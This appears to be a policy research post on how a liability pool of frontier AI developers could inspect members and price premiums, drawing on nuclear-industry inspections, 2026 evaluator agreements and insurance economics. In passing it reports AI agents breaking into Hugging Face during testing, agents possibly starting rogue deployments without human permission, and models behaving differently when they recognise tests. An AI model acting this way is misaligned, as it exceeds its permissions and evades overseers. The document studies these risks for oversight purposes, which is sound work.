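| A strong regulator | The NRC can shut a plant | Mostly does not hold: no comparable federal operating license |
| An insurer that insists on inspection | NEIL | Does not hold, but a pool could insist on it |

Developers could start before mature standards exist. INPO spent its first few years working out what to inspect and how, improving its methods as it went. The pace of change is a bigger problem, because a developer could release several generations of models if visits were two years apart. A pool would need to inspect more often and collect data continuously between visits. It could afford this. A team of 20 working for six weeks uses 120 person-weeks, so inspecting five developers twice a year would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 25 full-time staff.

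Competition is harder to overcome. When INPO began, most operators sold electricity to customers who had no other supplier, so they lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a plant. They continued to share information after some of them began competing in power markets. But they sold identical electricity, and a better maintenance schedule is not a very valuable trade secret. By contrast, an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI might learn how to build a better model.

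The nuclear industry now has a similar problem with companies developing new kinds of reactor. Some of them have had little contact with INPO. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that they understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO is preparing nondisclosure agreements so it can talk to some of them. These startups resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do.

A pool of AI developers would therefore have to rely mainly on permanent inspectors who do not work for any member. It would lose some of the up-to-date expertise that INPO gets by borrowing staff, but it would avoid a conflict of interest. An inspector on loan from a rival has a reason to be harsh if a bad rating for one member means lower charges for the others. The pool would also need advice on antitrust law, since regular meetings between chief executives of competing companies could look like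 collusion. Oil executives raised the same worry about a body like INPO.

Even a good inspection body would have trouble with a member that ignored its findings. INPO can report a dangerous plant to an agency with the power to close it. California can require a developer to follow its own safety framework, but this is much weaker than the power to suspend an operating license. A pool could partly make up for this by writing penalties into its membership contract, including expulsion, though expulsion would hurt a developer only if it needed the pool's cover.

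AI developers may also feel less dependent on one another's safety. Taylor and Wolak point out that electricity has other sources, so one nuclear accident could lead a country to close all its reactors. They contrast this with banking, where a crisis does less harm to the whole industry because people consider banks essential. If governments come to see AI as essential too, developers could expect to stay in business after a rival's catastrophe. They would then have less reason than nuclear operators to inspect one another, and more of their motive to do so would have to come from the charges in a liability pool.

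## What outsiders can inspect at frontier AI developers

INPO's inspectors spend two weeks inside a nuclear plant and can watch almost anything that affects safety. No frontier AI developer gives outsiders that much access, but in 2026 a few began to let outside evaluators see internal data, study unreleased models and interview staff. A liability pool can look to their agreements with evaluators for some idea of what it could ask its members to show.

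### Four levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular AI system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they monitor the company continuously and can rule out any significant deception.

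Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best that existed in January 2026 and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three evaluators that would gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

A pool that bases its charges on inspections gives members a reason to mislead the inspectors, so it would ideally want AAL-4. For now it would have to accept much less. The table shows roughly where today's arrangements fall on the scale.

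| Access | What the outsider sees | What stays hidden | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and reports | What the developer chooses to publish | Whether it is accurate and complete | Below AAL-1 |
| Tests of a finished model | How the model behaves | How the developer trained it and uses it internally | Up to AAL-1 |
| Review of a confidential risk report | The developer's reasoning and some of its evidence | Evidence the developer did not offer | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
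| Embedded evaluators | Internal data, systems and staff, within an agreed scope | Everything outside the scope | Approaching AAL-2 |

Outsiders who test a finished model at least don't have to rely on the developer's description of it. METR lists 15 such evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 in partnership with the developers and the other three, all of Chinese models, without them.

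These tests come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents, most of them running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so no test of a finished model could have prevented the break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument. It also argues that the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every internal use. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research is an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding that such evaluators are necessary, but the Hugging Face example supports that conclusion.

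Reviewers of a confidential risk report can judge the developer's reasoning as well as its product. Anthropic writes reports assessing the catastrophic risks from its models and shows METR unpublished material. For a review in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, based on other evidence that included its own tests, but did not think Anthropic's report had established this conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and limited choice of answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A pool could learn more from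 these criticisms than from METR's agreement, because a developer that reasons carelessly about a small risk may also do so about a large one.

A reviewer can also check whether a public report is more reassuring than the private version. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models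 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so they can look for evidence the developer didn't think to offer. Evaluators have also spent shorter periods inside developers to test particular safeguards. One METR employee spent three weeks stress-testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR announced the results on its *Updates* page in March 2026. In October, the same page reported the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A pool could run similar exercises at little expense.

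### METR's pilot with four developers

METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

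According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company supplied the same main kinds of evidence:

- Access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before answering.
- Non-public information about what those models could do.
- Information about how the company used AI internally and how it monitored that use.
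- Information about how quickly its AI was improving.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR also wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

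The companies could redact or anonymize facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction publicly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

Any company could also leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. All four companies named in the report stayed, but the option to leave silently would be a serious flaw in a liability pool. Suppose firms leave whenever an inspector flags them, and the inspector flags 70% of careless firms and 20% of careful ones. If outsiders know who joined, a firm's absence from the final report is as informative as a flag, and multiplies the odds that it is careless by 3.5. If the list of participants is secret and only half of all firms join, a careless firm has an 85% chance of being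 absent and a careful one 60%, so absence multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. A pool could avoid most of this loss of information by publishing the list at the start.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it pushed back on redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

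Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, and METR stood by its conclusions. But a pool needs comparisons to set its charges, and small unflattering details may help it tell careless members from careful ones. Even if the public report is entirely correct, a pool could not use it to decide which of the four companies should pay more.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal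 AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

From August 12 to October 29, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced the wider access. METR's effort equaled about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with about 120 for an INPO evaluation of one nuclear site.

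*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, and they would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

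Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

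Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories in this way. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them, and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

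McCandlish's argument has some force even for people who care only about safety, since a public recipe for faster AI research would probably worsen the race between developers. It is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence from an inspector bound to secrecy. A pool could let its inspectors use confidential evidence to set a member's rating and show that evidence only to that member, which would need it to contest its charge.

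METR's assessment measured the speed of Anthropic's research rather than its safety effort. If that speed has doubled, Anthropic's models may soon become more dangerous, but the company isn't necessarily careless. To judge whether it is, a pool would need to know whether Anthropic's testing and monitoring were keeping up. Someone with similar access could check this by comparing the time between new models with the time safety staff had to test each one.

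### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the four organizations listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) differ widely.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
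|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment, of monitoring, is likely |
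| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a six-person Apollo team that will examine training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. If all six work full-time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks there. That is nearly as much as an INPO team spends examining a whole nuclear plant, though Apollo will study only one kind of danger.

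OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

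This last right prevents OpenAI from hiding a problem completely. Suppose an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about poor monitoring. Apollo could not simply publish the allegation, but it could look for the warning in the records it could access, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. A refusal would not prove the allegation, since OpenAI might also refuse to confirm a false one. A pool should therefore let its inspectors report what they hear to the people who set the charges, with a note on how well they could verify it.

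Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also see transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can ask for more, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

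Transluce receives no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. A pool could follow this precedent by requiring members to send it the same unredacted report that their directors receive.

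Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

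OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome these voluntary agreements but also make clear that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

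The critics are right about the pledge, since it would be strange to let employees speak only to approved colleagues. The approved list is especially awkward because OpenAI had recently dismissed a safety researcher, who says the reason was contacts with METR. Staff with something to report may decide not to ask for permission.

All four projects are also mainly technical. None of the announced scopes covers how OpenAI decides whether to delay a launch, how much it spends on safety or what happens to employees who object. A pool that relied on these assessments would learn a lot about OpenAI's models and monitoring but much less about its safety culture.

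### Critics of METR's independence

METR has assessed or reviewed most of the leading American developers, so a pool would probably turn to it or to someone who trained there. Its critics doubt that it can be tough on companies whose cooperation it needs. One reader commented below the summary of METR's pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

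Others have pointed to personal and financial ties. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, to which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but acknowledges that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive financially if a developer stopped working with it. It would still lose the access that makes its work valuable, which donations cannot replace.

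METR's record is some evidence that it can resist pressure. It publicly judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it more access later in the year. METR (2026) also commented on whether Anthropic had redacted too much from another risk report, considering the scope of the five redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. Anthropic made four of the redactions to protect intellectual property, and METR thought they were labeled appropriately.

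METR agreed with Anthropic in both May and November that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows how either organization would behave if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using its best model. In a liability pool, even a milder finding could cost a member millions of dollars, so the evaluator would face more pressure than in a voluntary pilot.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

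Rival developers have tested each other's models at least once. In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the other could complete its tests.

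The companies found weaknesses in each other's products. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 did well on many of its tests. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests for false statements. These refusals reduced errors but made the models less useful. So a rival can produce a specific and unflattering report without a liability pool to motivate it.

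But neither company examined the other's unreleased models, staffing, alarms or launch decisions during the exercise. Each had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which could make the comparison unfair. A pool could use such exchanges to find dangerous behavior that a developer had missed, but it would learn little from them about safety effort.

Commercial rivalry soon limited other access. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Safety evaluation is hard to separate from competitive research, because an engineer who studies how a rival's model fails also learns how well it works.

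### Trade secrets and competition law

A developer has commercial and legal reasons to keep rivals away from its training methods. Under US federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that showed its methods to a rival without a strict confidentiality agreement could therefore lose the legal protection as well as the secret. Even with an agreement, the developer would struggle to prove that the rival's engineers had used what they saw.

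Competition law can stop rivals from sharing information even when they all want to. The Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have sometimes applied it to exchanges of information, particularly when these could help competitors coordinate prices or output. Safety inspectors would come across launch dates, plans for computing power and perhaps prices. If five developers compared launch dates and then all delayed their models, a regulator might suspect them of avoiding competition, even if they said they wanted more time for testing.

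The Justice Department's 1996 policy for healthcare providers, which other industries also used as a guide, covered exchanges of price and wage data through surveys. The department would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than 25%. It withdrew the policy in 2023 as outdated.

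A pool of five equal developers could have met those conditions by publishing only averages, but no member could have learned from an average which of the other four was careless. Peer monitoring requires information about particular companies, which also creates most of the legal risk.

An intermediary can reduce this conflict by collecting the sensitive facts and passing on only a judgment about safety. For example, it could tell the members that one developer had failed to repair its monitoring system for 60 days, without revealing what the system was monitoring or when the next model would launch. INPO similarly shows chief executives every plant's rating but sends the full report only to that plant's owner. Brundage and colleagues suggest further precautions, such as letting only some auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a restrictive agreement.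 They also suggest having an AI system summarize information too sensitive to share directly.

An intermediary that carried launch plans from one developer to another could itself become part of an unlawful agreement. The pool should write down its grounds for expelling a member and apply them equally, because a group of established companies that shuts out a competitor risks an antitrust claim, especially if the competitor needs the pool's insurance to operate.

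Several companies' secrets could also leak at once through the intermediary. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a code name. Attackers nevertheless stole a key that gave access to public AI models in March 2026, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A pool would need to check its inspectors' security before asking members to trust them.

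### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois now require large frontier developers to disclose some information, whether or not they belong to a pool. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarizes the duties under both laws and describes the Illinois law as similar.

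| Law | In force | Main duties to publish and report | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar duties | Every year from 2028 |

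SB 53 requires more than the table shows. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks and describes how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An inspector could learn from these summaries about dangers that arise before a release, but the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, although it must describe the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

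The incident reports would leave out most near misses, which are among the events a pool most wants to know about. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

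Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Until those audits begin in 2028, outsiders can inspect a developer only on terms it has accepted. A pool could set stronger terms now through its membership contract, requiring each member to hand over every incident report and risk assessment it sends to a state, report near misses that the law does not cover, and later supply the full Illinois audit.

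## Turning inspection findings into premiums

An inspector's report is more likely to change a developer's behavior if a bad one costs the developer money. A liability pool can do this by charging members more when their findings are worse. It has to decide which findings should raise premiums and by how much, knowing that its inspectors will flag some careful firms and pass some careless ones.

Suppose a developer can cut its yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% by spending $290 million a year on safety. The catastrophe would do $50 billion of damage, of which the developer could pay only $10 billion. The spending reduces society's expected losses by 0.9% of $50 billion, or $450 million a year, which is well above what it costs. But it reduces the developer's own expected losses by only 0.9% of $10 billion, or $90 million a year. The developer needs another $200 million a year of incentive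 before the spending makes financial sense.

### Why the charge has to come before the accident

A bigger fine after the catastrophe would not help, because the developer would have no money left to pay it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making injurers pay for harm with regulating their conduct in advance. The choice between them depends on whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for all the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

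AI developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favors liability. But they could not pay for all the harm from a catastrophe, and victims might struggle to trace that harm to a particular model, which favors regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally best, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

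A pool can privately combine the developer's own potential loss with a yearly charge based on inspections. The developer still loses its own $10 billion if it causes a catastrophe, which provides $90 million of the incentive, and the yearly charge provides the other $200 million.

Insurance without inspection would be worse for safety than no insurance. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) cites Shavell's later argument that compulsory full liability insurance leads firms to take no care if insurers cannot observe care. In this example, full cover at a flat price would remove even the developer's $90 million incentive to be careful.

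### Which findings should count

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when extra information improves a contract between a "principal", here the pool, and an "agent", here the developer, whose effort the principal cannot see. Call the developer's effort a, the outcome x (a catastrophe or a clean year), and the inspection result y. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together when effort is a. The inspection result adds nothing if this probability splits into two parts:

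f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Once the outcome is known, a signal adds no information about effort if the joint probability of the outcome and the signal splits into two factors, one that does not depend on effort and one that does not depend on the signal. Holmstrom proved that if the probability does not split this way, some contract that uses the signal makes both sides better off than the best contract based on the outcome alone. This result is called the informativeness principle, and it implies that a signal belongs in the contract if it adds information about effort beyond what the outcome gives.

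The amount of press coverage after a catastrophe would probably fail this test, since it depends on the disaster and not on how careful the firm had been. An inspection that flags 70% of careless firms and 20% of careful ones passes easily, because the flag reverses which kind of firm is more likely even when the outcome is the same. A careless firm has a 69% chance of a clean year with a flag, compared with 20% for a careful firm. The chance of a clean year without a flag is 30% for a careless firm and 80% for a careful one.

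A signal of effort can improve the contract however noisy it is, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. Holmstrom concluded that both sides can benefit from even the most casual supervision. A pass-or-fail result can help, and so can inspecting at random. But the principle does not show how much a signal is worth, so a pool still has to compare the benefit of an inspection with its cost.

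Holmstrom also assumed that the agent dislikes risk. An agent who didn't mind risk could bear the whole loss, and would then have a full incentive to be careful. A developer with many diversified shareholders may not mind risk much, but it doesn't have enough money to cover a $50 billion loss, which is the main reason the pool needs inspections.

### How large the surcharge must be

Suppose the pool inspects every member once a year and charges a surcharge S for a flag. A careless developer pays 0.7 × S on average and a careful one 0.2 × S, so being careful saves the developer 0.5 × S. This has to be at least $200 million, so S must be at least $400 million. In general:

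minimum surcharge = missing incentive ÷ (flag rate if careless − flag rate if careful)

A noisier inspection brings the two flag rates closer together, so the surcharge has to rise. The last row of the table shows what happens if the pool instead inspects each firm three times, independently, and charges only those flagged at least twice.

| Chance of a surcharge if careless | Chance of a surcharge if careful | Minimum surcharge | Average yearly cost to a careful firm |
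|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $250 million | $25 million |
| 70% | 20% | $400 million | $80 million |
| 60% | 40% | $1 billion | $400 million |
| 50% | 45% | $4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 78% (two flags out of three) | 10% (two flags out of three) | $294 million | $31 million |

Careful firms bear much of the cost of inaccurate inspections. If inspections flag 60% of careless firms and 40% of careful ones, a careful firm would pay more in mistaken surcharges than it spends on being careful, and would probably leave a voluntary pool. If the rates are 50% and 45%, the surcharge for a single flag would take 40% of everything the firm could pay. Repeating the inspection helps a lot, as long as the inspectors do not all miss the same things.

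The pool can return the surcharges to its members without weakening the incentive, because the incentive depends only on how much more a firm pays for failing than for passing. If the pool pays every member a fixed rebate of $80 million a year, a firm that passes gains $80 million, a flagged firm pays a net $320 million, and a careful firm breaks even on average. But a firm's rebate must not depend on its own surcharge. If five members split all the surcharges equally, a flagged firm gets back a fifth of what it paid, so the minimum surcharge rises to $500 million.

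Inspecting a random half of the members each year would save money but double the minimum surcharge to $800 million. The pool should set the surcharge above the minimum, since it will not know the flag rates or the cost of careful operation exactly. If the true flag rates are 60% and 40%, a $400 million surcharge provides only $80 million of incentive. If careful operation costs $350 million rather than $290 million, the minimum rises to $520 million. The minimum rises further if firms learn to fake a pass.

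For comparison, the safety ratings that American Nuclear Insurers used in the 1980s changed a typical reactor's premium by at most about $400,000 a year.

### Why an accurate premium is too small

Insurers normally try to charge each customer what they expect that customer to cost. Suppose the other members of the pool cover the $40 billion that the developer cannot pay. A careless developer then costs them an expected $400 million a year, and a careful one $40 million. If the pool could tell exactly how careful the developer was and charged these amounts, the difference of $360 million a year would be more than enough to make the developer careful.

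The same approach fails when inspections are imperfect. If half of all developers are careless, a flagged developer has a 78% chance of being careless and an expected cost of $320 million. A developer that passes has a 27% chance of being careless and an expected cost of $138 million. The $182 million difference is less than half the required surcharge and gives the developer only $91 million of incentive to be careful.

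The problem gets worse as more members become careful. If the surcharge persuades every member to be careful, every flag is a false alarm, and an insurer that priced only expected losses would stop charging for flags. Members would then have no reason to stay careful. Holmstrom similarly noted that the best contract seems to punish the agent for evidence of low effort, even though the principal can already work out how much effort a rational agent will make.

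The pool therefore has to commit to its surcharges in advance and collect them even from a firm it believes to be careful. Letting members vote each year on whether to waive them would be unwise, because a flagged developer could argue convincingly for a waiver, and every other member would know that it might need one the next year.

### Making firms put more at stake

A pool that could not inspect its members might try to make them lose more in a catastrophe. Biais and colleagues studied this problem, using the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as one example. In their model, a manager can secretly save money by neglecting safety, which makes a large, rare loss more likely. The manager will be careful only if a loss costs them at least the saving from neglect divided by the increase in risk.

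For the developer here, that is $290 million divided by 0.9%, or about $32 billion. It has only $10 billion to lose.

The best contract in the model closes this gap by building up the manager's stake and limiting the firm's size. The manager receives no pay until the firm has gone long enough without a loss, and the firm can expand only when the manager's stake is large enough. A loss reduces the stake and suspends pay. If the remaining stake is too small to keep the manager careful at the firm's current size, the firm must shrink. Biais and colleagues assume that the saving from neglect is proportional to size, so a $10 billion stake would be enough for a developer 31% as large as this one.

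Shrinking a developer after it causes a catastrophe would come too late for the victims, though the threat might still make the developer more careful. The rule linking size to stake is more useful because a pool can apply it before anything goes wrong. For example, the pool could require a member to set aside more money before starting a much larger training run. Biais and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should tie a bank's size to its capital and make managers' pay depend on long-term results.

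Inspections reduce the amount a developer needs to have at stake. A developer would need $32 billion at stake with no surcharge and about $21 billion with a $200 million surcharge, but $10 billion is enough with the $400 million surcharge. A pool with poor inspectors should therefore demand larger reserves.

### Charges for activity and charges for care

A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by driving fewer miles or by driving each mile more carefully. Economists call the first a change in activity and the second a change in care. As Trout points out, insurers often find care harder to assess, and therefore harder to reward.

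Friedman suggests dividing a bankrupt developer's bill among its rivals using a formula that might include each rival's computing power, the size of its models (measured in parameters) and its revenue from AI. Friedman compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, charges banks according to a mix of financial and risk measures.

Friedman's three inputs mainly measure activity. Charging for activity is useful because even a careful developer adds some risk with each more powerful model, and a charge makes it consider whether the model is worth that risk. But two developers of the same size would pay the same share however carefully each worked, and one that used extra computing power to test its models more thoroughly might even pay more. Model size also doesn't reliably indicate danger. Friedman warns that a regulation based on parameter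 counts could soon miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities, and the formula has the same weakness.

Adding a measure of care to the formula would not solve the problem, because a developer pays its share only when a rival has a catastrophe. Suppose there are five developers, and taking care cuts a developer's share of a rival's $40 billion shortfall from 25% to 15%. A careful developer then saves $4 billion each time a rival causes a catastrophe. If its four rivals are careful too, the chance of this is about 0.4% a year, so the expected saving is $16 million a year. Even if all four are careless, the expected saving is only about $160 million a year, still less than the missing $200 million.

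A yearly premium can provide a much stronger reward. The mutual insurer that Friedman suggests could have several tiers, with basic cover for members that meet minimum safety standards and more cover for those that exceed them. Each member's contributions could reflect its risk.

The premium could have one part for activity and another for care. In the example, the activity part would be $40 million a year, which is the expected cost that a careful developer of this size imposes on the other members. It would rise as the developer grew. The care part would be the $400 million surcharge for a flag. This should also grow with the developer, since a larger firm can save more by neglecting safety. If the cost of care and the developer's ability to pay both doubled, the minimum surcharge would double to $800 million.

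### Can an insurer price a developer's care?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can turn inspection findings into premiums, because they largely failed to do so for cybersecurity. Cyber insurers typically sent customers long questionnaires, from which they could learn whether a company used encryption but often not whether it had set the encryption up properly. Unable to measure security well, most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Companies often got no discount for improving their security, so they had little financial reason to do it.

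Schwarcz and Wolff also explain why insurers kept using questionnaires when better methods existed. Brokers and customers disliked intrusive assessments, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose business to one that didn't. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Even their claims records did not always show which safeguards a company had in place, partly because lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes did not want this written down in case it came up in court.

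They expect AI to be at least as difficult, because the systems are more complex and experts agree even less about which safeguards work. In their view, insurers would mostly help AI companies limit their liability, for instance by bringing in lawyers or requiring symbolic safeguards. They prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents, such as California's SB 53.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed to require certain safeguards, such as logging in with more than a password. AI insurers could likewise refuse to cover any company that does not meet a strong safety standard. To apply such a rule, an insurer does not need to work out how much safer one customer is than another.

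Trout also defends crude premiums, which discourage risky activity even if they do not reward care. Cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers can set the overall level of premiums well enough from factors like company size and industry. But profits are weak evidence that customers are safe, because an insurer can make money from careless customers if it charges them all enough.

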